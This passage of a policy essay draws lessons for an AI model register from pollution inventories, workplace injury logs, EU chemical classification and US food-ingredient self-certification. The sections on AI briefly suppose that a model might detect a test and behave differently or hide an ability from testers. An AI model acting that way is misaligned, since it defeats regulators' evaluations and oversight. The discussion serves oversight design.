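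Other researchers have tested the figures for particular industries. In *The Toxic Release Inventory: Fact or Fiction?* (2007), Koehler and Spengler argued that aluminium smelters had under-reported their emissions of polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, several of which cause cancer. For coal-fired power stations, Peng and colleagues divided each station's reported mercury emissions by the heat from the fuel it had burned. Some results after 2009 were lower than expected even for stations with advanced pollution controls, which suggests that these stations underestimated their emissions. They matched the emissions and fuel databases by location, so they may have paired some stations with the wrong fuel data. Still, anyone with both databases can use this method to find reports worth checking.

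Air measurements near homes can show a danger even if nobody knows which plant misreported. In August 2026 the Environmental Integrity Project (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for stricter enforcement of environmental law, sampled the air at three residential sites in Port Neches and Groves, Texas. Over five days, concentrations of ethylene oxide, a gas that causes cancer, averaged 172, 75 and 50 parts per trillion. The EPA's highest acceptable lifetime cancer risk corresponds to 11 parts per trillion. Research groups from Johns Hopkins University and the company Aerodyne Research ran three continuous analysers at the site with the highest reading and got similar results.

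Five days of readings in August can't establish how much gas residents breathe over a lifetime or whether any plant filed a false report. But residents can use them to ask the regulator for an explanation without relying on a plant's own estimate.

### Dropping below the threshold

A facility can disappear from the inventory while polluting almost as much as before. Suppose a factory uses 10,100 pounds of cleaning solvent one year, and 40% of it evaporates. It reports a release of 4,040 pounds. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds and releases 3,960. Because its use is now below the 10,000-pound reporting threshold, it doesn't have to report anything. Its actual releases have fallen by 80 pounds, but anyone adding up the public figures will see a fall of 4,040.

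Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated the size of this effect in Massachusetts, where facilities must disclose how much of a chemical they use as well as how much they release. When they stop reporting a chemical, the state's form lets them explain why, so Bennear could estimate how many had dropped below the reporting threshold but were still using the chemical. She found that up to 40% of the observed decline in reported releases might come from these facilities. When she ranked facilities by releases and divided them into four equal groups, up to 45% of the placements might be wrong.

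These are upper limits for one state, and they don't show how many facilities stayed below the threshold on purpose. A factory may use less solvent because it sells less paint or has found a safer substitute. Either way, a missing report often doesn't mean that the pollution has stopped.

Facilities that were always below the reporting threshold can matter too. In *GIS Modeling of Air Toxics Releases from TRI-Reporting and Non-TRI-Reporting Facilities*, Dolinoy and Miranda (2004) modelled air pollution from one industry in Durham County, North Carolina. Including facilities that did not have to report significantly changed the modelled amount and location of pollution. Thresholds also differ a lot between countries. Japan's threshold for mercury is one tonne, about 220 times the American one. Peng and colleagues cite a study that found Japanese facilities' reports covered only about 0.1%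 of the country's estimated mercury emissions to air, though part of that gap comes from sources that no facility would report.

### Polluting when the monitor is off

Independent measurements are less useful if polluters know when someone will take them. Many air monitors in the United States run only once every six days, and the EPA publishes the schedule. Using satellite data, Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, found that the air was significantly worse on unmonitored days. Zou attributes the difference to short-term cuts in pollution on monitored days, especially when a city was at risk of breaking federal limits. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that some local governments helped bring about the cuts. They had a reason to, because a city that fails the federal standard faces stricter rules.

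The largest gaps tended to be in places with wood-product manufacturing and mining, according to the American Economic Association, whose journal published the study. That fits Zou's explanation, but the correlation doesn't prove that plants in those industries timed their emissions.

The EPA Office of Inspector General (2025) later also compared fine-particle pollution when monitors were on and off, using satellite and model data. Federal News Network's *Does your air quality data tell the whole story?* (2026) reports that pollution was on average 4% higher when monitors meant to run daily were off, and 9% higher when monitors that run every third day were off. Of the sites that operated intermittently, 35.7% had worse air on average when offline. The average gaps are more worrying than this share, which is weak evidence by itself because random variation would make the air slightly worse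 on unmonitored days at many sites with honest operators.

The EPA Office of Inspector General did not identify malicious behaviour at any site, but small gaps in monitoring can have legal consequences. According to a summary by the law firm Mitchell Williams, 18% of the sites with worse air when offline would have shown their area failing the federal standard instead of meeting it, had the monitors been running. The firm adds that the EPA lacks the capacity to find under-reported pollution among so much data, so a local agency could switch off a monitor on a day when it expected bad air.

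Independently controlled monitors can help check official pollution data. In *Air pollution data in five Chinese cities differs* (2021), Turiel and Kaufmann compared readings from local government stations with those from US embassies and consulates and found statistically significant differences. The differences alone don't show which readings are right, but nobody could have found them without the American monitors.

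### Whether publication reduces pollution

Investors reacted when the EPA first released the inventory's figures in June 1989. James Hamilton found in *Pollution as News* (1995) that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value that day, after adjusting for overall market movement. Journalists were also more likely to write about companies with higher pollution figures. The losses suggest that investors learned something new from the figures, though they may have worried more about lawsuits and future regulation than about the pollution itself.

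*Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most after that first release later cut their reported emissions more than others in the same industry. This is some of the best evidence that publication changed what companies did, because an industry-wide trend should have affected the other companies too.

Konar and Cohen's finding could still have other explanations. A company whose figures shocked investors may have had an unusually bad year, in which case its emissions would probably have fallen anyway. More importantly, they measured emissions with the same self-reported data that investors were reacting to. A company could improve its figures by polluting less, choosing a more favourable estimation method or simply reporting less. Long and colleagues cite the study as evidence that market conditions affect what companies report.

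The total decline in reported releases is even weaker evidence, since other laws were also forcing companies to cut pollution. In Canada, reported emissions fell by an estimated 38% in the first three years of a similar inventory. Walker cites research that attributes most of the reductions reported there in the 1990s to ordinary regulation, and some of the largest came from facilities facing new rules or enforcement. Walker also cites a 1998 study of the American inventory in which half of the industries studied had reported waste reductions that came from reclassifying the waste.

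Evidence from drinking water isolates the effect of publication more convincingly. A 1996 law made American water suppliers send their customers an annual report on contaminants and violations. Large suppliers had to mail it directly, but smaller ones could sometimes use a local newspaper. *The impacts of the “right to know”* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) studied 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. It estimated that the larger suppliers, which had to mail their reports, reduced total violations by 30% to 44% as a result, and violations that posed more serious risks to health by 40% to 57%.

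Comparing the two groups of suppliers matters because violations might have fallen even without the mailing rule. Suppose each group starts with ten violations. After the law takes effect, the suppliers that must mail have five, and those that don't have to mail have eight. Violations fell by half among the suppliers that must mail, but if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, those suppliers would have had eight violations without the rule. The rule therefore prevented three of eight violations, or 37.5%.

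The calculation is reliable only if the assumption about the trend is right. Large suppliers may have had more money to adapt to new safety standards during the same period, which would make the mailings look more effective than they were. Suppliers also do much of the sampling themselves, so they have some influence over how many violations become known. But the finding is encouraging, because the mailed reports seem to have reduced serious violations as well as minor ones. It may also matter that customers received the reports without having to look for them.

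### What a register of AI models can take from this

Publication can influence AI developers even if some of their entries are wrong, but the entries must give readers something to react to. Investors in 1989 could compare companies' pounds of pollution. If Larkfield reports only that Tern 2 is below the biological weapons threshold, and every rival reports the same about its own model, investors and customers will learn little. Test results would be more informative if the developers used comparable tests. Few businesses that use a model are likely to browse a government database, so it may also help to send them its entry, as with water bills and newspapers.

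A false entry would be hard to detect from the register alone. Outsiders would need to test Tern 2 themselves, much as the Environmental Integrity Project sampled the air in Texas. The microbiologist could do this once the model is on sale, but only on the public version, with its filters switched on. Getting serious help with a biological weapon would be strong evidence against Larkfield's classification, but if she got none, she couldn't tell whether the model lacked the ability or the filters blocked it. To find out, a regulator would need access to the version that Larkfield's staff tested.

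The regulator should also avoid announcing exactly when and how it will test. A polluter can clean up on the day a monitor runs, and a developer could likewise give a visiting evaluator a more restricted version of its model than its customers use. The regulator could compare the two versions by opening ordinary customer accounts under other names, though this wouldn't help if the model detected the test and behaved differently. As the Gujarat experiment showed, a second measurement is useful only if the people taking it can report what they find without being penalised.

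The effect of reporting thresholds may be even stronger for AI than for chemicals. If Larkfield plans a model at 1.01 × 10²⁶ operations, it can cut training by 2%, to 9.9 × 10²⁵, and escape both California's and New York's laws. The model would be almost as capable, but Larkfield wouldn't have to publish anything about it. A capability threshold is even easier to stay under, because the developer may only need to run a weaker test.

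Massachusetts's reporting system suggests a partial remedy. Facilities there disclose how much of a chemical they use and can say why they stopped reporting it, so researchers can distinguish some real improvements from cases where a chemical merely dropped out of the reports. The operators of a register could similarly ask developers for the training compute and test results of models somewhat below a threshold, and for an explanation when a successor to a registered model does not need an entry. Some developers would then aim for the lower limit, but their models would have to be noticeably less powerful to stay out of the register.

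## What do employers' own injury records show about self-reporting?

American employers' own records leave out a large share of workplace injuries. In studies of seven states, official statistics based on those records missed between about a quarter and two thirds of the injuries that kept people off work for more than a few days. Someone at the company has to decide whether a cut hand or a bad back counts, so injury records are a closer parallel to a developer's judgement of its own model than pollution inventories, which record quantities. Injury records are also easier to check, because injured people often appear in other records too.

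### What the employer decides

Employers with more than ten employees must keep a log of work-related injuries and illnesses, unless their industry has historically had few of them. The log, Form 300, lists each injured worker, what happened and how many days the worker missed or spent on lighter duties. Form 301 describes each case in more detail, and Form 300A gives the totals for the year.

The employer decides whether each injury is related to work and whether it needed more than first aid. Suppose a worker at the paint factory cuts her hand on a drum. If a nurse closes the cut with adhesive strips, that is first aid, and the factory can leave it off the log as long as she can do her normal job. If the cut needs stitches, the factory has to record it. Back pain is harder to classify. If a colleague lifts drums all week but also moved house on Saturday, the factory has to judge whether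 his work contributed to the pain.

Larkfield's committee makes a similar judgement when it decides whether Tern 2 gives "significant help". OSHA's rule is much clearer than Larkfield's, but employers still evade it. In GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009), a health practitioner described a manager who took an injured worker to one provider after another until one certified that the injury needed only first aid.

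GAO also surveyed doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who specialise in occupational health. More than a third said that company officials or workers had asked them to give inadequate treatment to keep an injury off the log. Company officials had pressed 53% of the practitioners surveyed to play down injuries, and workers had pressed 47%. Some workers feared losing their jobs. Some employers gave prizes to workers at sites with few recorded injuries, so a worker who reported one could cause colleagues to miss out. Employers worried about the cost of workers' compensation (the insurance that pays injured employees) and about losing contracts. The survey doesn't show how often practitioners gave in, but 44% thought the pressure had at least a minor effect on the accuracy of the records.

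### What OSHA receives and publishes

Employers have to post their yearly injury totals at the workplace from February to April. OSHA has also required many of them to file online, but it has twice reversed its position on how much detail they must submit.

| Rule | Who files yearly totals (Form 300A) | Who files individual cases (Forms 300 and 301) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Sites with 250 or more employees, and sites with 20–249 in designated industries | Sites with 250 or more employees |
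| 2019 | The same | Nobody |
| 2023 | The same sizes, with an updated list of industries | Sites with 100 or more employees in certain designated industries |

The trade magazine Waste Today reported that OSHA justified the rollback by citing privacy and the burden on employers. The Department of Labor (2022) proposed collecting the case details again, arguing that they would help OSHA find dangerous workplaces and give workers more information. The 2023 requirements still applied in December 2026. Occupational Health & Safety's *Court Ruling Shows a Hard Copy Form 300A Doesn't Replace Required Online Filing* (2026) gives 2 March 2027 as the deadline for 2026 data.

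OSHA makes some of the information public, according to R&R Magazine's *OSHA Proposes Rule to Amend Federal Occupational Injury, Illness Recordkeeping Regulation*. Readers can use the yearly totals to compare two factories, but they would need the case descriptions to check how either factory classified a particular injury. Those descriptions also reveal the most about the people who were hurt.

Many employers don't file their required injury reports at all. *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2026) describes an audit by the Labor Department's inspector general, which found that an average of 59% of establishments failed to submit them each year between 2016 and 2020. OSHA couldn't tell which establishments had to report, so it couldn't remind the right employers or effectively cite those that ignored the rule. Penalties can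 also be small. In a 2025 case, a Michigan court upheld a $600 penalty against a company that had kept its totals on paper but had not filed them online, according to Occupational Health & Safety.

A register of AI models would have far fewer filers to track, but its operator could have the same difficulty if the duty to file depended on training compute, which developers rarely publish.

### How a second list exposes missing entries

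Comparing an employer's injury log with a list that someone else compiled can reveal injuries missing from the log. In an invented example, the paint factory and its neighbours recorded 60 injuries in a year. The workers' compensation system has 50 claims from the same companies, and 30 of the injuries appear in both.

| | Claimed compensation | Did not claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the log | 30 | 30 | 60 |
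| Not on the log | 20 | 20 (estimated) | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Matching the two lists immediately reveals 20 injuries that the companies did not record. It also allows an estimate of how many are on neither list. The logs include 30 of the 50 people who claimed compensation, or 60%. If they also include 60% of the people who didn't claim, the 60 recorded injuries are 60% of the total, which must be 100. The general formula is

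total = (number on list A × number on list B) ÷ number on both

Biologists developed this method, known as capture–recapture, to count wild animals.

The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other. That is doubtful for injuries, since a worker who never tells her boss will probably appear on neither list. The two lists then overlap more than they would by chance, and the estimated total is too low. Missed matches make the estimate too high, because a researcher who doesn't notice that Bob on one list is Robert on the other counts too little overlap.

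### How many injuries are missing

The Bureau of Labor Statistics asks a sample of employers to report the injuries on their logs and uses the answers for the official national figures. In *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness is Missed*, Rosenman, Kalush and colleagues (2006) compared the bureau's 1999 to 2001 survey data for Michigan with four other databases. They matched individual people in the survey and in compensation records for injuries and illnesses that caused more than seven days off work. After they scaled up the sample to the whole state, an average of 13,685 cases a year appeared in both sources, 17,115 only in the survey and 48,579 only in the compensation records.

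The survey therefore missed 61% of the cases that appeared in either source, and 68% once the researchers added their estimate of 15,654 cases that were in neither. The researchers calculated that estimate separately for different facilities and types of injury. Applying the simple formula to the statewide totals would give a much larger number.

Some companies reported no injuries in the survey, but compensation records alone suggested that these companies had about 35,000 cases a year. A report of zero injuries, like a negative classification, gives a regulator nothing to follow up, and only the compensation records showed that many of these reports were wrong.

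The Michigan study's best-known and least certain result is Rosenman and colleagues' estimate that the state had 869,034 work-related injuries and illnesses a year, three times the official figure. For this estimate, they assumed that the survey missed minor cases as often as those with more than a week off work. When they compared only the number of cases from each company across all five databases, the survey seemed to include 74% of them. That figure is probably too favourable to employers, because this method counts five cases in one database and five in another as the same five people.

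Boden and Ozonoff (2008) did a similar comparison for Minnesota, New Mexico, Oregon, Washington, West Virginia and Wisconsin in *Capture–Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*. They counted injuries that caused more than three days off work, or more than seven in New Mexico. The survey captured from 51% of these injuries in New Mexico to 76% in West Virginia, and missed almost 340,000 across the six states between 1998 and 2001. The compensation systems also missed more than 180,000.

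Those figures assume that the two sources are independent. Boden and Ozonoff also calculated that more than 610,000 injuries would be missing from the survey if an injury's odds of reaching the compensation system were five times higher when it was in the survey.

These six states are probably a better guide than Michigan. The bureau samples individual workplaces, while compensation records usually identify only the company. If a restaurant chain has ten branches and the sample includes only two, a claim from one of the other eight can look like an injury the chain failed to report. Boden and Ozonoff corrected for this and suspect it explains part of the difference. They also warn against applying their results to the whole country, because the states varied so much.

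Employers can fail to record an injury without meaning to hide it. The person who fills in the log may not know the rules, may never hear about the injury, or may wrongly think that only injuries eligible for compensation count. Some injuries come to light after the company has answered the survey. An injured worker has little reason to check the log, because her benefits don't depend on it.

Even amputations are missing from the official statistics, as CDC's *Work-Related Amputations* describes, so confusion about borderline cases can't explain all of the underreporting. *Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization* found 2,887 workers in Michigan who were hospitalized with severe work-related injuries or illnesses between 2016 and 2018. Employers had reported only 1,260 of these cases (44%) to OSHA, and the share did not improve significantly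 over the three years. Employers also reported 257 cases that did not qualify, including heart attacks and emergency department visits without an overnight stay, so some of them clearly misunderstood the rule.

### Why OSHA's audits looked better

OSHA used to audit employers' records itself, with much more reassuring results. Each year it checked about 250 of roughly 130,000 worksites in dangerous industries. A contractor analysed three years of these audits and found that employers had recorded over 90% of cases accurately.

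According to GAO, the audits could miss so much partly because inspectors relied mainly on documents from the employer, such as medical records, accident reports and records of absences. Interviews with workers were the only independent source, but they were optional. Inspectors held them in only about half of the audits, and then usually with fewer workers than the procedures recommended. An audit could take place two and a half years after an injury, when the worker might have left or forgotten the details. OSHA agreed to require interviews and to carry out audits sooner.

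The audits and the matching studies covered different workplaces, so their results aren't directly comparable. The audits also included compensation records when the employer supplied them, which should have exposed some missing injuries. But an auditor who depends on the employer's files can find few mistakes that don't show up in them. An auditor who checked Larkfield's entry against the company's own test reports would have the same problem if Larkfield had never run a demanding test.

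### Inspections and bad publicity

More honest reporting can make a workplace look more dangerous. In the late 1980s, OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor records, after which the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled. Levine (2012) used this example in testimony to Congress to explain that employers' logs are a poor measure of whether inspections work, because an inspector may make a factory safer and also make it record more of its injuries.

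Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, therefore used compensation claims instead. Between 1996 and 2006, California's safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. The researchers compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that the agency had not chosen. The inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries than expected (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of their injuries fell by 26%. The improvement lasted at least five years, and inspections had no detectable effect on jobs, sales or firm survival.

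This is good evidence, but it isn't quite a randomised trial, because the researchers didn't have the list from which California had drawn the inspected workplaces and had to build the comparison group themselves. The Department of Labor's review of the study therefore rated the evidence as moderate.

A later study did use results from a real lottery, which OSHA ran between 2001 and 2010 to choose which sites with high injury rates to inspect. Arnold Ventures, which funded the research, reports that being selected for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over about four years, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. In the published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimate that an actual inspection reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years. They also calculate that OSHA could have prevented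 up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the sites where inspections were likely to help most. Inspecting the sites with the most expected injuries would have been nearly as effective. A regulator therefore needs good data to choose sites well, and a company that hides its injuries can avoid being inspected.

Publicity can also change employers' behaviour. In 2009 OSHA began sending local media and trade publications press releases about violations that led to fines of at least $40,000. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used that cutoff as a natural experiment. A factory fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but only the first got a press release. After a release, other facilities violated the rules less and had fewer injuries. The average improvement among nearby facilities was 73%, according to *Study*, a summary in the trade magazine JLC. OSHA would have needed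 210 more inspections to have the same effect as one press release.

Johnson found signs that employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from their workers. The American Economic Association notes that publicity may therefore work less well where unions and local newspapers are weak.

The press releases concerned violations inspectors had found, not injuries employers had reported. An employer could avoid that publicity by following the rules, but when OSHA publishes employers' own injury figures, an employer can also avoid bad publicity by leaving injuries out of its records. Johnson's result is therefore better evidence for publishing a regulator's finding that Larkfield misclassified Tern 2 than for publishing Larkfield's own classification.

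### A second list for AI models

Tern 2 may have had no users outside Larkfield before its release, so there is no equivalent of the compensation records. A worker with a badly cut hand knows she is hurt, and her doctor and insurer will each have a record of the injury. If Larkfield wrongly places Tern 2 below its biological weapons threshold, nobody is hurt at first. Even after an attack, the victims might never learn that the attackers had help from a model.

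The injured worker and her doctor are most like the people who have tested the model, such as Larkfield's own staff and the biologist who called its help serious. But these testers usually report to the company, and Larkfield can choose its biologists much as the manager chose a doctor. Michigan deals with this by requiring doctors and hospitals to report suspected work-related illnesses directly to the state. A similar rule for AI would require testers to send their findings to the regulator as well as to the developer.

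The regulator could then apply capture–recapture to the tests. Suppose two teams work separately to find ways of getting dangerous biological help from Tern 2. One finds 12 and the other finds 10, with six found by both. The formula estimates a total of 20. The teams have found 16 of these, so about four would remain. The real number could be higher, because testers with similar training tend to find the same weaknesses, and a model that detects a test may hide an ability from both teams. Someone would still have to judge whether the help was "significant".

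## What happens when firms classify chemicals and food ingredients themselves?

Chemical companies in the European Union classify the hazards of most of their products themselves, and a public database shows whether other sellers of the same substance agree. In the United States, a food company can conclude that a new ingredient is safe without telling the regulator that the ingredient exists. Both decisions are closer to a developer's classification of its own model than an injury log is, because they are judgments about what a product could do rather than records of what has already happened.

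### How a company classifies a chemical

Under the EU's 2008 Regulation on Classification, Labelling and Packaging (CLP), a small share of substances have an official classification. Companies must classify the rest themselves from the available data, as the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) explains. The classification determines the warning label and the packaging, and often which other laws apply.

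Some of the criteria are numerical. For poisoning by mouth, a company uses the dose that kills half the animals in a test. If that dose is above 50 and up to 300 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the substance falls in category 3 and its label carries a skull and crossbones. If it is above 300 and up to 2,000, the substance falls in category 4, which requires only an exclamation mark. Suppose two companies sell the same solvent to the paint factory, and one relies on a study that found a lethal dose of 280 milligrams per kilogram while the other relies on a study that found 340. Both apply the rule correctly, but the first company's drums carry a skull and crossbones and the second's carry an exclamation mark.

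For hazards such as cancer, a company has to weigh animal studies, human cases and other evidence together, including studies that found no effect. The company therefore has about as much room for judgement as an AI developer interpreting its own test results.

The company then has a month from putting the substance on the market to notify the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which adds the classification to its public Classification and Labelling Inventory. According to *The Classification and Labelling Inventory*, a guide by Ireland's Health and Safety Authority, a manufacturer or importer must notify ECHA of any substance it classifies as hazardous, whatever the quantity. It must also notify ECHA of any substance it has to register under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, which generally requires registration from one tonne a year. A company that makes 500 kilograms of a substance a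 year and considers it harmless therefore doesn't have to notify ECHA, so some decisions that a substance isn't hazardous never reach the inventory.

### How disagreement becomes visible

The inventory groups identical classifications of a substance and gives the number of notifiers for each. Suppose 100 companies have notified the paint factory's solvent. Seventy put it in category 4, 20 in category 3, and 10 don't classify it as hazardous. If they all sell the same substance in the same form, at least 30 must be wrong, whichever classification is right. In general, the minimum number of errors is the number of notifiers minus the size of the largest group.

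Anyone can do this calculation without knowing any toxicology. But it doesn't show which companies are wrong, since the 70 may all have copied the same old mistake. It also can't detect an error that every notifier has made.

Readers can see that companies disagree only if the inventory also publishes classifications of a substance as not hazardous. Until September 2012 the public inventory left some of these out. ECHA's *The C&L Inventory to contain all information on hazardous substances* (2012) announced that they would be included, after users had complained that the picture was skewed. Without them, readers would have seen that 90 companies called the solvent hazardous, but not that ten disagreed.

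Companies had notified conflicting classifications for about a quarter of substances in March 2013, according to a presentation by ECHA (2013). That share probably understates how often companies disagree when more than one classifies the same substance, because it also counts substances with only one notifier, which can't have a conflict. DGUV's *Classification and Labelling Inventory (C&L)*, a guide by Germany's statutory accident insurers, now reports numerous different classifications for most substances.

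Neither figure is an error rate. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2865*, which revised CLP, some conflicts are legitimate because companies' products may differ in their impurities or come in different forms, such as powder or liquid. Others arise because companies use different data, interpret the data differently or leave old entries in place. *Chemical respiratory sensitization*, a 2024 review of chemicals that cause asthma and similar allergies, treats the notified entries as not updated since the 2010 deadline for submitting them. ECHA doesn't check entries for accuracy, and HSA's *C&L Inventory* warns that a clerical error can look like a disagreement because software groups the entries.

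Conflicting classifications can also distort competition. *Fulfilling the criteria for CLP classification* points out that two companies that classify the same substance differently could follow different rules for it. The company with the milder classification might then have lower costs, as might a developer that classifies its model too low.

### The duty to agree and to give reasons

Article 41 of CLP requires companies that submit different classifications for the same substance to "make every effort" to agree on one entry, unless they have a good reason to differ. For years this was hard, partly because companies could see in the public inventory how many others had classified a substance differently, but not who they were.

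This changed on 1 July 2026 under the 2024 revision. ECHA must now publish the date of the latest update and the notifier's name, unless the company can justify keeping its name confidential. According to Landbell Group's *Classification & Labelling and eChemPortal* (2026), companies had until 30 June to request confidentiality. ECHA must also look for unjustified requests, using automated screening and random manual checks. If it considers an entry incomplete, wrong or out of date, it must ask the company to correct it.

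The revision also requires a notifier to explain any departure from the most severe classification already in the inventory. A newcomer that put the solvent in category 4 would have to say why it had not chosen category 3, and a company that wanted to be the first to choose category 2 would also have to give its reasons. This is a sensible rule for self-classification because it requires an explanation where another notifier has already reached a different conclusion, and it uses the strictest classification as the point of comparison.

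It is less clear how much of this the public will see. The revised law's list of what ECHA must publish doesn't expressly include the reasons, although ECHA (2025) says in a presentation that they will be public. There is also no evidence yet on whether companies now agree more often.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2439* (2025) postponed several other parts of the revision to save companies money, but kept the July date for the rules on names and reasons. In the same month, the EU removed the summary of grounds from the AI Act's register of exempted systems. A company that sells a solvent in Europe may therefore have to explain why it classifies the solvent as less hazardous than its rivals do, while one that exempts its recruitment software only has to name the legal condition it relies on.

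In Great Britain, by contrast, companies have not had to notify the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), of how they classify chemicals since 21 May 2026 (HSE, *Changes to the GB CLP Regulation*, 2026). Steptoe's *Make your views known* reports that the HSE called the duty "disproportionately burdensome". The HSE had never set up a database for the notifications after Britain left the EU, and it thought building one would cost too much. Without a database, the public got nothing from the notifications, so the case for abolishing them was fairly strong, although the HSE could have built the database instead.

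### How an official classification overrides the companies

The EU can settle a disagreement with a harmonised classification, which binds every company that sells the substance. A national authority usually proposes it, though the European Commission can ask ECHA to prepare a proposal and companies can sometimes submit their own. ECHA's Committee for Risk Assessment gives an opinion, and the Commission decides. Once the decision applies, companies must use the harmonised classification for the hazards it covers, but they still have to classify the substance themselves for any others.

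The companies that had jointly registered titanium dioxide, the white pigment in most paint, did not classify it as hazardous. In 2016 France proposed classifying it as a presumed human carcinogen when inhaled. The committee chose the milder category of suspected carcinogen in 2017, and the Commission adopted that classification for certain powders in October 2019. From October 2021 companies had to use it, even if they had previously notified a different one.

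Manufacturers and others challenged the decision. The EU's General Court annulled it in November 2022, finding that the committee had made a clear error in assessing the main study, and the Court of Justice upheld the annulment in August 2025. Companies are therefore responsible again for deciding whether inhaled titanium dioxide can cause cancer, and a company that considers it a carcinogen may say so in the inventory.

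The case shows that the EU can overrule an entire industry and that the industry can contest the EU's reasons, but more than five years passed between the proposal and the date the classification took effect. Few substances receive a harmonised classification. When ECHA relaunched the inventory in May 2025, it held about seven million company classifications of some 350,000 substances, according to National Law Review's *ECHA's Redesigned C&L Inventory Available in ECHA CHEM*, but only about 4,400 harmonised ones. ECHA designed the new version to help users find the classification with the most agreement. This may encourage companies to copy the majority, which would increase the apparent agreement without adding evidence.

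### Food ingredients that companies need not disclose

Since 1958, US law has required companies to get approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for new food additives. The law exempts ingredients that are "generally recognized as safe", or GRAS. An ingredient is GRAS only if the data needed to show that its intended use is safe are public and qualified experts generally agree that the use is safe. It must meet the same safety standard as an approved additive, a reasonable certainty of no harm.

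A company may decide by itself that its ingredient is "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS). According to JD Supra's *Reforming GRAS*, it can notify the FDA and hope for a letter saying that the agency has no questions, or it can start selling without telling anyone. In the second case, the law requires the safety data to be public but not the company's conclusion.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed this system in 2010 and found that the FDA generally had no information about conclusions that companies had not reported. The agency also had not taken steps to limit conflicts of interest among the experts companies use, and had not systematically reconsidered older ingredients in light of new evidence. GAO recommended that the FDA require every company to give it basic facts about each conclusion, such as the ingredient's identity and intended uses, and that the FDA post these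 facts on its website. This would have created a simple public register, but the FDA's final rule in 2016 left notification voluntary.

Nobody knows how many undisclosed conclusions there are. *Navigating the U.S. Food Additive Regulatory Program* (Neltner, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2011) estimated about 1,000, partly from interviews with people in the industry. In an economic analysis for its current reform proposal, *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, the FDA still uses that estimate as its lower limit, assumes an upper limit of 3,000 and works from the midpoint. An expert panel of the flavour industry's own association has evaluated another 1,740 flavourings that rely on the exemption.

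In *Generally Recognized as Secret*, a report for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental campaign group, Neltner and Maffini (2014) identified 275 chemicals from 56 companies that appeared to be on sale for use in food without notice to the FDA. They had to piece this together from companies' public statements and marketing, so they could find only ingredients that companies had chosen to advertise.

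### Who decides that an ingredient is safe

*Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food* (Neltner, Alger and colleagues, 2013) examined 451 safety conclusions that companies had voluntarily reported to the FDA between 1997 and 2012. Manufacturers' own employees made 22.4% of them, employees of consulting firms hired by the manufacturers made 13.3%, and expert panels picked by the manufacturers or their consultants made the other 64.3%. At least one of the same ten people sat on 225 of the 290 panels.

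The study counted only financial ties, so it doesn't show that any of these ingredients was unsafe. It also covers only conclusions that companies were willing to show the FDA. Nobody has comparable figures for the conclusions they kept private, and there is little reason to expect that those were reached more independently when no regulator would read them.

The FDA's own reviews give some idea of how well companies' conclusions hold up. By March 2025 the agency had completed 1,215 reviews of voluntary notices:

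| Outcome | Notices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| FDA had no questions | 961 | 79% |
| Company asked FDA to stop its review | 231 | 19% |
| FDA found the grounds insufficient | 23 | 2% |

The FDA rejected very few notices, but about one review in five ended without a favourable letter. Some companies may have withdrawn their notices to correct a technical fault and resubmit, and others because they learned that a rejection was coming. A company that withdraws its notice can still sell the ingredient based on its own conclusion that it is safe, so a withdrawal doesn't protect consumers.

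In its economic analysis, the FDA assumes that undisclosed ingredients resemble the notified ones. If they would fail to get a favourable letter at the same rate, about 400 of the estimated 2,000 would be in doubt. The real number could be higher, because companies with weak evidence have more reason not to notify the FDA, or lower, because some companies may not bother to do so for obviously harmless ingredients.

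The figures for animal food fit the idea that companies don't disclose weak cases. Almost half of the 71 completed reviews of animal food ended without a favourable letter, compared with 19% for human food. The FDA notes that regulators in some states don't accept undisclosed conclusions about animal feed, so companies with weak evidence may find it harder to avoid a review. However, 71 is a small number of reviews, and the animal and human food notices may differ in other ways.

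Secrecy can also delay the response to an unsafe ingredient. In 2022, nearly 400 people reported falling ill after eating a frozen lentil dish from Daily Harvest. The company named tara flour, a protein-rich ingredient made from the seeds of a South American tree, as the suspected cause. The FDA did not announce until 2024 that tara flour did not qualify as generally recognized as safe. A notice would have given the agency a chance to ask for evidence before anyone ate the dish, though it might not have exposed the danger.

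### The reform proposed in 2026

FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2026), a rule proposed on 11 August, would make notices compulsory. The public can comment until 9 December. According to Manatt's *FDA Closing the GRAS Loophole*, the rule would take effect 60 days after its final publication and companies would have another 18 months to comply, so the requirement is unlikely to apply before the second half of 2028.

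Companies would still make the first decision, and they could sell an ingredient before filing the notice and while the FDA reviewed it, according to AGG's *Self-GRAS No More*. The consequence of not notifying would also be mild. The FDA intends to count it as one factor when choosing which ingredients to review, Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026) reports. The Better Food Disclosure Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would be tougher because it would treat an ingredient as adulterated if it did not meet new notification and listing requirements.

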